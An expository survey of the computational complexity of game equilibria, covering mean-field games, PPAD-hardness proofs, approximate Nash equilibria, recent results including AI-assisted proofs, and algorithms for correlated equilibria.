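A stochastic game with thousands of players has too many joint states to list. If the players are alike and each cares only about how the others are distributed, as in an anonymous game, we can model the distribution instead of the individual players. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions developed *mean-field games* from this idea around 2006, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines independently did the same.

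Let $m_t(s)$ be the share of the population in state $s$ at time $t$. In the limit of infinitely many players, one person has no effect on $m$, so each faces an ordinary one-player problem:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a,m_t) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,m_t)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big].$$

If everyone uses the strategy $\pi$, the population evolves according to

$$m_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} m_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,m_t).$$

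A *mean-field equilibrium* is a strategy and a sequence of distributions such that the strategy is a best response to the distributions and produces them when everyone follows it. Algorithms compute the best response backwards from the end of the game and the distributions forwards from the start, so they usually alternate between the two computations until the strategy and distributions are consistent with each other.

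As a one-step example, suppose the bridge takes 20 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, and the tunnel always takes 12 minutes. In the mean-field equilibrium, 60% of drivers use the bridge, and both routes take 12 minutes.

With finitely many drivers, each can take the bridge with probability 0.6. This isn't quite an equilibrium, because a driver on the bridge adds to its traffic. With 20 drivers, a driver who takes the bridge spends 12.4 minutes on it on average, so a driver could save 0.24 minutes on average by always taking the tunnel. With 1,000 drivers, the saving is about a third of a second.

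Lasry and Lions showed that the equilibrium is unique under a condition that roughly means people prefer to avoid crowds. When people prefer to join crowds, there can be several equilibria. For example, if people want to use whichever messaging app others use, everyone using any one app is an equilibrium, and the equations alone don't determine which one the population reaches.

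## Proofs that Nash equilibria are hard to compute

A two-player game with 1,000 actions per player has two million payoffs, which fit in a small file. Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even when the payoff table is this small, so a compact representation cannot remove the difficulty.

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard, but that approach is a poor fit for finding Nash equilibria. NP-complete problems ask whether a solution exists, and Nash's theorem already guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium. If finding one were NP-hard, an equilibrium of a suitable game could serve as a short proof that a given logical formula has no solution, and most researchers doubt that such proofs always exist. The complexity class PPAD fits better. Its standard problem, End-of-a-Line, formalizes the search for the end of a path.

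### End-of-a-Line

The input is a pair of circuits, $S$ for "successor" and $P$ for "predecessor", which each turn a string of $n$ bits into another. There is an arrow from $x$ to $y$ if $S(x) = y$ and $P(y) = x$. The string of all zeros has an arrow out and none in. The task, as Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, defines it, is to find an $x$ with

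$$P(S(x)) \ne x \quad\text{or}\quad S(P(x)) \ne x \ne 0^n.$$

The first condition holds at the end of a path, and the second holds at the start of a path other than the known one.

Suppose $n = 3$ and the arrows are 000 → 101 → 010 and 011 → 110. The valid answers are 010, 110 and 011, and any one of them solves the problem. Checking all eight strings is easy here, but with 100 bits there are about $10^{30}$ strings, even though the circuits may have only a few thousand gates. Finding the end of the particular path that starts at the all-zeros string is believed to be much harder still.

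### From lines to games

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with three or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players. An exact equilibrium may need irrational probabilities when there are three or more players, so for those games the theorem is about finding an ε-equilibrium, where the input specifies ε.

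One half of the proof shows that the problem belongs to PPAD. Nash's argument used Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees that a continuous function from a cube to itself maps some point to itself. One can prove Brouwer's theorem by cutting the cube into cells and following a path through them, which is an End-of-a-Line problem. Farina notes in *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)* that nobody knows a proof of Nash's theorem that avoids Brouwer's. The other half of the proof explains why by turning any End-of-a-Line problem into a Brouwer function and then into a game.

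The construction turns paths into a function on a cube. It cuts the cube into tiny cells and gives each cell one of four colours. Three of the colours each move a point slightly along a different axis, and the fourth moves it backwards along all three. Near a border between cells, the function averages the directions of the neighbouring cells. A point stays still only if the directions cancel, which requires all four colours nearby. The construction turns each path into a thin tube through the cube and colours the cells so that the four colours meet only at unknown ends of tubes.

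**Function to circuit.** A circuit whose wires carry numbers between 0 and 1 computes this function. It reads a point's binary digits, runs $S$ and $P$ to find the colour, and adds the movement. The output feeds back into the input, so any wire values that satisfy every gate give a fixed point. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) gives a small example with a constant 1/2, a comparison and a copy. The comparison outputs 1 if the constant exceeds $b$ and 0 if it is smaller, and $b$ copies the output. If $b$ were above 1/2, the comparison would set it to 0, and if $b$ were below 1/2, to 1, so the only solution is $b = 1/2$.

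**Circuit to graphical game.** Each number becomes a player who can be "on" or "off", and the number is her probability of being on. To add the numbers of players X and Y, introduce a helper W and an output player Z:

- W earns 1 for each of X and Y that is on if she chooses off, and 1 if Z is on if she chooses on.
- Z earns 1 if her choice differs from W's.

Suppose X is on with probability 0.3 and Y with probability 0.4. If Z were on with probability 0.8, W would choose on, since 0.8 is more than 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Z would then choose off for certain, which contradicts the 0.8. If Z were on with probability 0.6, W would choose off and Z would choose on for certain, again a contradiction. So in equilibrium Z is on with probability 0.7. If the probabilities for X and Y add up to more than 1, Z is on for certain.

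Other payoffs for W give subtraction and multiplication by a constant. A comparison needs only one player, who earns X's number by choosing on and Y's by choosing off. When the numbers are equal, she may choose either or randomize between them, so the comparison can give a meaningless result at a border between cells. The proof gets around this by evaluating the function at many nearby points and averaging the results.

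**Graphical game to two players.** We can arrange the gadgets so that the players form two sides, each player interacts only with players on the other side, and each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from these pairwise games. In the two-player game, Alice controls all the players on one side and Bob controls all those on the other. Call these players their clients, and suppose each side has 100. Alice picks one client and an action for it, Bob does the same, and the pairwise game between the two clients determines the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1.

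Alice might neglect some clients, so the construction adds a side bet. Both players number their clients from 1 to 100, and if they pick the same number, Bob pays Alice $K = 100{,}000$. Suppose that in equilibrium Alice picked one client more often than another by over $1/K$. Matching the favoured client would cost Bob more than any gadget could repay, so he would never pick its number. But Bob picks some number at least 1% of the time, and Alice would expect to win at least 1,000 by picking it too, so she would abandon the favoured client. This contradiction shows that her probabilities all lie within 0.00001 of 1%. Each client's strategy is then the probability that Alice chooses "on" when she picks that client.

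Because the bet is large, bringing all payoffs between 0 and 1 requires dividing them by about $K$, which also shrinks the errors that the gadgets can tolerate. The construction therefore proves hardness only for an ε that shrinks as the number of actions grows.

The gadget game is both graphical and polymatrix, so finding an equilibrium in either kind of game is as hard as finding one in a two-player game written as a payoff table. Finding an equilibrium in a three-player zero-sum game is also PPAD-complete, as Cai and Daskalakis point out in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games*.

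### Finding a good equilibrium

Nash's theorem guarantees some equilibrium but not one with high payoffs, so the question of whether a good one exists can be NP-hard. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved this in 1989. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later gave a construction that starts from a logical formula with $n$ variables. Each of two players can name a variable or its negation, challenge a variable, challenge a clause of the formula, or opt out. The payoffs are:

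- If they name choices that don't contradict each other, each gets $n-1$.
- A player who challenges a variable gets 0 if the other named it or its negation, and $n$ if the other named something else.
- A player who challenges a clause gets 0 if the other's choice makes it true, and $n$ if the other named something else.
- A player who opts out alone gets $n-1$ and the other gets 0. If both opt out, each gets 0.01.
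- In all other cases a player gets $n-4$.

If some assignment makes the formula true, both players can name one of its $n$ true choices uniformly at random, and each earns $n-1$. Challenging a variable fails one time in $n$, so it also averages $n-1$. Challenging a clause averages at most $n-1$, because every clause contains at least one true choice. Opting out earns $n-1$ too, so this is an equilibrium.

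If no assignment satisfies the formula, the only equilibrium is for both players to opt out. With ten variables, the best equilibrium gives each player a payoff of either 9 or 0.01, and determining which requires deciding whether the formula has a solution. Even roughly approximating the best total equilibrium payoff is therefore NP-hard.

### Congestion games

In a congestion game, players who switch one at a time to better choices always reach a pure equilibrium, in which no one randomises, because each switch lowers Rosenthal's potential. The problem of finding such an equilibrium belongs to the complexity class *PLS* (polynomial local search). In a PLS problem, each candidate has a score, a fast algorithm finds a better neighbouring candidate if there is one, and a solution is a candidate with no better neighbour. Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved in 2004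 that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. But they also showed that a standard minimum-cost flow algorithm finds one in polynomial time in a road network where all drivers share the same start and destination.

When mixed strategies are allowed, finding an equilibrium of a congestion game is in PLS, because a pure equilibrium also counts as a mixed one. It is also in PPAD, as it is for other games. In 2021 Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved that the problem is as hard as finding a point where gradient descent on a smooth function stops. Together with a result by John Fearnley and colleagues, this makes it complete for the intersection of PPAD and PLS.

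This is weaker evidence of hardness than completeness for PPAD or PLS alone, because a fast algorithm for all of either class would solve the mixed problem.

### Small supports are enough for approximate equilibria

An approximate equilibrium may be enough when an exact one is too hard to compute. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player randomizes over few actions.

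Suppose Alice and Bob play an exact equilibrium of a game with $n$ actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. We draw $k$ actions at random from Bob's strategy, and his new strategy plays each draw with probability $1/k$. We do the same for Alice. Suppose this changes every action's average payoff by at most ε/2. Alice's new strategy uses only actions from her old one. Each of these earned the maximum, $v$, against Bob's old strategy, so each earns at least $v - ε/2$ against his new one. No action earns more than $v + ε/2$ against his new strategy, so Alice can gain at most ε by deviating. The same holds for Bob.

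A sample large enough to achieve this must exist. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $k$ independent numbers between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by ε/2 or more in a given direction with probability at most $e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. With two players, $n$ actions and two directions, there are $4n$ ways to fail. If $4n e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2} < 1$, then some draw avoids them all, which gives

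$$k > \frac{2\ln(4n)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The table gives the smallest $k$ that the formula allows:

| Actions per player | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67 | 1,659 | 165,881 |
| 1,000,000 | 122 | 3,041 | 304,037 |

When ε = 0.1, the bound is useless with 1,000 actions, because it allows more draws than there are actions. It starts to help at about 1,800 actions. With a million, it guarantees an approximate equilibrium that uses at most 0.3% of the actions.

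The theorem also gives an algorithm, which checks whether each pair of samples is an approximate equilibrium. Its running time is $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$, which is *quasipolynomial* for fixed ε. For a million actions and ε = 0.1, there are about $10^{18{,}000}$ pairs, so the search is infeasible in practice. The theorem is still useful for showing that simple approximate equilibria exist.

### Rubinstein's matching lower bound

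If finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game were PPAD-complete for a constant ε, the quasipolynomial algorithm for this problem would solve every problem in PPAD in quasipolynomial time. Researchers doubt that this is possible, so they try to prove a quasipolynomial lower bound instead.

The *Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD* is the assumption that End-of-a-Line takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$, where $n$ is the combined description length of the two circuits and the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than $n$ by a factor polynomial in $\log n$. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, if this hypothesis holds, there is a constant ε for which finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game with $N$ actions takes time at least $N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}}$. This lower bound nearly matches the best known algorithm, which takes time $N^{O(\log N)}$ for constant ε.

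The proof converts an End-of-a-Line problem of size $n$ into a game with about $N = 2^{\sqrt n}$ actions. Since $\log N$ is about $\sqrt n$, $2^n$ steps on the original problem correspond to about $N^{\log N}$ steps on the game. Alice's strategy represents a point $a$ and Bob's a point $b$. Alice does best when $a$ is close to $b$, and Bob does best when $b$ is close to $f(a)$, where $f$ is a Brouwer function that encodes the paths in the End-of-a-Line problem. At equilibrium, $a$ is a fixed point of $f$.

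Rubinstein had to overcome two obstacles. First, in earlier constructions, a step along a path changed very few coordinates, so a point could be nearly fixed without being near an end of a path. He encoded the points with an *error-correcting code*, which makes any two of them differ in a constant fraction of their coordinates. Second, each of Alice's actions can describe only about $\sqrt n$ coordinates, but Bob's payoff depends on $f(a)$. Rubinstein therefore used *probabilistically checkable proofs*, which let a checker verify a long proof by reading a small random part of it, to build an $f$ whose individual outputs can be calculated from about $\sqrt n$ inputs.

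### The best guarantees for two players

Any two-player game has an epsilon equilibrium with ε = 1/2 that takes three steps to find. Alice picks any action, Bob picks a best response to it, and Alice finds her best response to Bob's action. Alice then plays her first action and her best response with probability 1/2 each. She plays optimally half the time, so she can gain at most 1/2 by deviating. Bob's action is a best response to Alice's first action, which she plays half the time, so he can also gain at most 1/2.

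Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis reached 0.3393 in 2008 with a different approach. Their descent algorithm adjusts both players' strategies to reduce the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching strategies. When no small change reduces it further, the algorithm uses the result to build a better pair of strategies. The next improvement, to 1/3, came fifteen years later. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, then reached about 0.3095 with a new way of mixing strategies after the descent. All three guarantees include an extra error that can be made as small as one likes.

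Li and Li used OpenAI's Codex, which proposed the algorithm and developed the proof. They started the project after Davit Gondauri sent them a preprint with a guarantee of $1/3 - 7.5 \times 10^{-45}$.

Rubinstein's theorem proves hardness only for some small, unspecified constant. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 0.1, for example, is open.

### Games with many players

Suppose each player in a game has two actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If everyone flips a fair coin, each player's expected payoff is the average of her two actions' payoffs, so she can gain at most 1/2 by switching to one of them. Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley, Alexandros Hollender and Themistoklis Melissourgos proved that finding an ε-equilibrium of a graphical game is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/2, even when each player has only two actions. Unless PPAD = P, no polynomial-time algorithm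 can therefore guarantee a constant ε below the 1/2 that coin flipping achieves.

Earlier hardness results had far smaller values of $ε$. Rubinstein (2018), in *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games*, proved hardness for circuit games at $ε = 10^{-8}$, under a stricter definition of approximate equilibrium that requires every action a player uses to be nearly optimal. Surprisingly, all of his hard games have equilibria in which no player randomises.

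The larger constants came from a simpler starting problem, introduced in *Pure-Circuit* (2022), in which each variable is 0, 1 or undecided. NOT and OR gates work as usual on definite inputs, and their outputs are unrestricted when the inputs don't determine the result. A PURIFY gate copies a definite input to both of its outputs, and if the input is undecided, at least one output must be 0 or 1. Without PURIFY, leaving every variable undecided would satisfy all the gates. A game that simulates these gates only has to distinguish a clear 0 from a clear 1, so it can tolerate large errors.

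The arithmetic circuits used in the original proof cannot give equally strong hardness results. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) proved in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* that finding values that satisfy every gate to within ε is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and takes polynomial time when ε is 1/6 or more.

#### Hardness close to one

When the number of players is fixed and the number of actions can grow, the best polynomial-time approximation guarantees are worse for games with more players. Li and Li's earlier framework gives 1/2 for three players, and a standard extension turns a guarantee of $\alpha$ for $r$ players into $1/(2-\alpha)$ for $r+1$. This gives 2/3 for four players and 3/4 for five, and the values approach 1, which is no guarantee.

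*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes the PPAD version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proves that, for every constant ε below 1, there is a number of players at which finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasipolynomial time.

Some proofs turn a hard game into a larger one in which each player names a list of action combinations from the original game, one for each of $t$ rounds. In every round, a filter reduces the weight of lists whose current entry scores poorly, until a fixed fraction $q$ of the total weight remains. A player earns 1 if the filter never reduces the weight of her list and 0 otherwise, so the average payoff is at most $q^t$. With $q = 1/2$ and seven rounds, that is less than 0.008.

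If the players' strategies don't reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, then in every round many lists score noticeably below the best, and the whole reduction falls on those lists. So a player who names a best-scoring entry in every round survives with probability close to 1, if there are enough players for random variation to average out. Her gain from deviating is close to 1, so these strategies are far from equilibrium.

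If the PPAD hypothesis holds, the result also contradicts a conjecture by Deligkas and three co-authors that some polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation of 1/2 for graphical games with any number of actions.

#### Counting payoff queries

Some lower bounds need no unproved assumption. Suppose an algorithm can learn about a game only by asking for the payoffs at chosen combinations of actions. Rubinstein proved in a 2016 paper that, for some constant $ε$, finding an $ε$-equilibrium among $n$ players takes exponentially many queries. This bound is for games with arbitrary payoff tables. Paul Goldberg and Aaron Roth showed that polynomially many queries suffice for any family of games with short descriptions, although computing an equilibrium from the answers may still take very long.

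### A PCP theorem for PPAD

Alice has 100 clients in the two-player construction, and a constant ε limits only her average loss. She could play badly for a few of them, breaking the gates they represent, and still be in an approximate equilibrium. To prove hardness for constant ε this way, we need a circuit problem that stays hard when some gates may fail.

Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that such a problem exists. Their *PCP-for-PPAD conjecture*, named after the PCP theorem, a similar result for NP, is that for some constants ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates to within ε. An unreleased OpenAI model proved the conjecture in a paper that the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". "Quasilinear" means that the circuit's length is at most the length of the original End-of-a-Line problem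 times a power of its logarithm.

Several results that had assumed the conjecture therefore became unconditional. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) had shown that the conjecture implies hardness for markets in which buyers with fixed budgets accept purchases slightly worse than the best they can afford. It also showed that, for a broad class of these markets, proving hardness would prove the conjecture. Other researchers had relied on the conjecture to show that approximate equilibria in stochastic games are hard to compute.

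Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for every constant ε if δ, the fraction of gates that may fail, is more than a fifth.

#### Shrinking epsilon

In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) used the conjecture to study two-player games in which ε shrinks as the game grows. The search over small supports has $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ in the exponent of its running time, so halving ε quadruples the exponent. Earlier lower bounds had only $1/\varepsilon$ in the exponent, which left room for much faster algorithms. Golowich proved that no algorithm can improve the exponent $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ by any fixed power, as long as ε shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$. Because the PCP theorem has been proved, this result now depends only on the PPAD version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.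 GPT-5.6-sol ultra generated the results.

The older method starts from a game with $m$ players who each have a few neighbours. Alice and Bob each choose actions for a block of $k$ players. Two random blocks contain about $k^2/m$ interacting pairs, so with 10,000 players, blocks of 100 are needed to expect about one. Researchers call this *birthday repetition*, after the birthday paradox. When ε is small, fewer interactions are enough, but if the blocks are smaller, most pairs of blocks contain no interacting players. Golowich gave Alice a few large blocks and Bob many small ones, so that every pair of blocks interacts. Large blocks would normally give Alice too many actions, so she chooses from a small set of their possible assignments whose mixtures can still represent everything needed.

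### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The original *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three variables or negations per clause has a solution. It states that every algorithm needs time at least $2^{cn}$ for $n$ variables and some constant $c > 0$. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it is false, and Anthropic released its own. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm runs in time

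$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

apart from polynomial factors.

The improvement is very gradual. If we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is still $n$ at $n = 2^{16}$ and is only down to $n/2$ at $n = 2^{256}$. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm simply tries every possibility for any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

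The PPAD version still stands because the tilde in $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$ hides factors of powers of $\log n$. An End-of-a-Line problem can be written as a 3-SAT formula of proportional length, so the new algorithm solves it slightly faster than $2^{cn}$. But it reduces the exponent by a factor smaller than a power of $\log n$, which the hypothesis already allowed. Deng and colleagues make the same point about the hypothesis's original wording. Rubinstein's lower bound, the amplification result and Golowich's bound for Nash equilibria all use this version, so the refutation doesn't affect them.

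Some results about games assume the original Exponential Time Hypothesis. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein used it in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(logn)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis* to show that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff takes quasipolynomial time. Golowich used it for *free games*, in which a referee asks two cooperating players independent random questions and the problem is to estimate their best chance of winning.

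The premise of these results no longer holds, but a slightly weaker one can replace it. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing it with the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* of 1990, which is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithm is consistent with this hypothesis. They show that many old lower bounds still hold with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. A reduction from 3-SAT to a game of size $N \approx 2^{\sqrt n}$, as in birthday repetition, would still rule out running times of $N^{(\log N)^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The lower bound for approximately best equilibria therefore weakens only slightly.

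### What worst-case proofs leave open

A hardness proof needs only one hard family of games, and these proofs construct games that simulate a circuit following paths through a cube. Nobody has shown that real games, such as auctions and card games, contain such structure.

Suppose we add random noise of at most σ to every payoff of a hard game. An exact equilibrium of the noisy game is an epsilon equilibrium of the original with $ε = 2σ$, because each of the two payoffs a player compares shifts by at most σ. Finding epsilon equilibria is hard when ε shrinks polynomially with the game's size, so noise of that size cannot make the hard games easy. In 2020, Shant Boodaghians and colleagues proved that they stay hard even under noise of constant size. But these results add noise to specially constructed games, and a game whose payoffs are all drawn at random may be much easier to solve. The evidence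 on how long typical games take comes mainly from computer experiments.

The theorems also concern how running time grows with the size of the game. They rule out an algorithm that scales well on every game, but they don't give the running time for a particular game with 1,000 actions. The quasipolynomial bounds omit constants, and Rubinstein's ε may be far smaller than the accuracy anyone wants.

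If firms in a market always reached a Nash equilibrium after a reasonable number of simple adjustments, a computer could simulate them and solve every PPAD problem quickly. So if PPAD contains hard problems, no such process reaches equilibrium that quickly in every game. The proofs do not rule out a process that does so in all the games people actually play.

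## Correlated equilibrium and where it is easier to compute

Nash equilibrium requires players to randomise independently, so its conditions multiply unknown probabilities. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear, because the unknowns are the probabilities of combinations of all players' actions. With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, the linear program has $m^n$ unknowns and $nm(m-1)$ incentive constraints. The total payoff is linear in the same probabilities, so a computer can also find a correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

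For a compact representation, the linear program can be exponentially larger than the input. The symmetric game with twenty players and two actions takes 40 numbers to describe, but its program has more than a million unknowns and only 40 incentive constraints. A linear program with few constraints always has a solution with few unknowns above zero. Some correlated equilibrium of this game therefore uses at most 41 combinations of actions, and the difficulty is finding suitable ones among more than a million.

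### The ellipsoid against hope

In 2008, Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden published in full a polynomial-time method for computing a correlated equilibrium. The method needs a game with a short list of actions for each player and a fast algorithm for the expected-utility problem. Graphical, symmetric, congestion, polymatrix and action-graph games all qualify (Jiang and Leyton-Brown 2018, *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*).

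The method works on the dual of the linear program. Imagine a sceptic who wants to prove that a game has no correlated equilibrium. She puts a weight $y_i(a_i \to b_i) \ge 0$ on each temptation, meaning each case in which player $i$ hears $a_i$ and plays $b_i$ instead. Her proof succeeds if the weighted gains from switching add up to at least 1 at every combination of actions:

$$\sum_i \sum_{b_i} y_i(a_i \to b_i)\,\big[u_i(b_i,a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big] \ge 1 \quad \text{for every } a.$$

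In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains on average by switching from a recommended action, so if such weights existed, no correlated equilibrium could. The dual has few unknowns but one constraint for every combination of actions.

The sceptic always fails. In Chicken, suppose she puts weight 1 on Alice switching from yield to dare and weight 2 on the reverse. If Alice yields with probability 2/3, the switches away from yielding have total weight $\tfrac23 \times 1$ and the switches back have $\tfrac13 \times 2$. These are equal, so switching doesn't change how often Alice plays each action. If Bob chooses independently of her, it doesn't change her average payoff either. For any weights, we can find such a mixed strategy for every player by solving a small set of linear equations. When all players use these strategies independently, the weighted gain averages exactly zero, so it cannot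 be at least 1 at every combination of actions.

The algorithm turns this argument into a search:

1. Start with a large ball that would contain a solution to the dual if there were one.
2. Take the weights at its centre and compute the independent strategies that refute them.
3. Average the dual's constraints under those strategies. The result is a single inequality that the centre violates, so cut away the centre's side and enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid.
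4. Repeat until the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution.
5. Solve a new linear program whose only unknowns are the probabilities of mixing the strategy profiles found along the way.

Together, the inequalities collected in step 3 rule out every set of weights, so by duality some mixture of the collected profiles is a correlated equilibrium. The coefficients in steps 3 and 5 are differences between average payoffs, so the method needs a fast way to calculate expected utility. To use the result, a mediator picks one of the profiles at random and then draws each player's action from it independently. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden called the method "ellipsoid against hope" because it searches for a solution that cannot exist.

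The method fails for circuit games, where calculating expected utility is hard, and it doesn't apply directly to resource-graph games, where a player may have exponentially many actions.

### A numerical flaw and its repair

In 2010 Noah Stein, Pablo Parrilo and Asuman Ozdaglar showed that the original algorithm can miss an exact equilibrium. Each inequality from step 3 averages very many constraints, so it can need more digits than any one of them. The stopping size in step 4 was set for the shorter numbers, so the collected inequalities might still have a solution when the algorithm stops. They found a symmetric game with three players and two actions each on which the algorithm fails. The algorithm treats identical players identically, and the game's only correlated equilibrium that mixes symmetric independent strategies has irrational probabilities.

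Jiang and Leyton-Brown repaired the method by replacing each profile of mixed strategies with a single combination of actions. The weighted gain averages zero under the mixed strategies, so for at least one of Alice's actions the average is zero or below. The procedure fixes that action, does the same for Bob, and continues through the players. With twenty players and two actions each, it calculates the average at most 40 times and ends at one combination where the gain is at most zero. The inequality for that combination is one of the dual's own constraints, so it needs no extra digits.

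The repaired algorithm finds an exact equilibrium with rational probabilities that uses at most $1 + nm(m-1)$ combinations, which is 41 in the twenty-player game. It can handle the symmetric game that caused the problem because it goes through the players in order, which lets it treat identical players differently.

The guaranteed running time is polynomial but can still be very long. For twenty players with two actions each and whole-number payoffs up to 7, the bound in their proof is about 18 trillion ellipsoid steps. They say the bound can be tightened, and that their cuts remove more at each step than the original ones did.

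### The best correlated equilibrium

Finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in many compact forms. For graphical games, one proof turns a logical formula with three variables or negations per clause into a game. Each variable becomes a player who chooses "true" or "false" and always gets 0. Each clause becomes an observer with only one action, who gets 1 if the players' choices make the clause true and 0 otherwise. Each observer's payoff table has only eight entries, so the game's description stays small. Nobody can gain by disobeying a recommendation, so every distribution over the players' choices is a correlated equilibrium. The highest total payoff equals the number of clauses exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

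The ellipsoid method doesn't help because, with an objective added, it must find at each step the combination of actions that maximises total payoff minus the weighted gains from switching. The averaging argument shows only that some combination has a weighted gain of at most zero. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed that this search is easy in anonymous games with a limited number of actions and in graphical games of bounded treewidth, so the best equilibrium can be computed there. For other games, Jiang and Leyton-Brown suggest a heuristic that chooses combinations with high total payoffs during the ellipsoid steps, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best equilibrium.

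### Recommendations during a game

In a game tree, the type of correlated equilibrium depends on when the players hear their recommendations. If the mediator gives each player a complete plan before play starts, the result is an ordinary correlated equilibrium of the game's normal form. In an *extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008), the mediator also picks a move for every information set in advance, but a player learns each move only when she reaches that information set.

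The delay can make honest signals possible. Suppose a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and only she knows which. She applies to a firm in a blue or a green envelope, and both colours are free. The firm gains 2 by hiring a hard worker, loses 3 by hiring a lazy one and gets 0 if it rejects her. The worker only wants the job.

If the worker sees her whole plan in advance, the firm never hires in any correlated equilibrium. She knows which colour she would use if she were hard-working, so she can choose the colour more likely to get her hired, whether she is hard-working or lazy. If the firm hired at all, it would then hire lazy workers as often as hard-working ones and lose 0.5 on average for each application it accepted.

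Suppose now that the mediator secretly picks a random colour as the password. It tells a worker the password if she is hard-working and gives her an independently chosen random colour if she is lazy. When the envelope arrives, the mediator tells the firm whether to hire. Hard workers always get the job and lazy ones get it half the time, so a hired worker is hard-working with probability 2/3. The firm averages $\tfrac23(2) - \tfrac13(3) = \tfrac13$ when told to hire, so it obeys. When told to reject, it knows the worker is lazy. A lazy worker cannot improve her guess.

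A variant of the ellipsoid method finds an extensive-form correlated equilibrium of any game tree with perfect recall in polynomial time, though not necessarily the best one. Von Stengel and Forges proved that in two-player games without chance moves, a polynomial number of linear constraints describes the whole set of these equilibria, so a linear program can find the best one. Later work extended this to two-player games in which everyone sees the chance moves. The envelope game is in neither class because the chance move that sets the worker's temperament is private.

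Deciding whether a game has an extensive-form correlated equilibrium with at least a given total payoff is NP-hard when the game has private chance moves, even for two players. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025) proved a matching upper bound in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, so the problem is NP-complete. The same is true for several coarse versions of the equilibrium.

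Ordinary correlated equilibria are much harder to compute. Cheval and colleagues constructed games of modest size in which every optimal ordinary correlated equilibrium uses exponentially many combinations of plans. They also proved that the decision problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In 2026 Florian Horn strengthened this to EXPTIME-hardness. EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, contains problems with no polynomial-time algorithm, so the decision problem has none either, whether or not P equals NP.

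In a payoff table, the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium. In a game tree, however, polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a Nash equilibrium with a given total payoff exists, while the same question for ordinary correlated equilibria probably needs more.

### Finding any ordinary correlated equilibrium of a tree

Computing even one ordinary correlated equilibrium of a game tree, good or not, was an unsolved problem for years because the actions in the tree's normal form are complete plans, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. If a player has a billion plans, the linear program has about $10^{18}$ incentive constraints for her alone, one for each pair of a plan she might be told to play and a plan she might play instead. The dual has as many unknowns, so even the ellipsoid method would take far too long.

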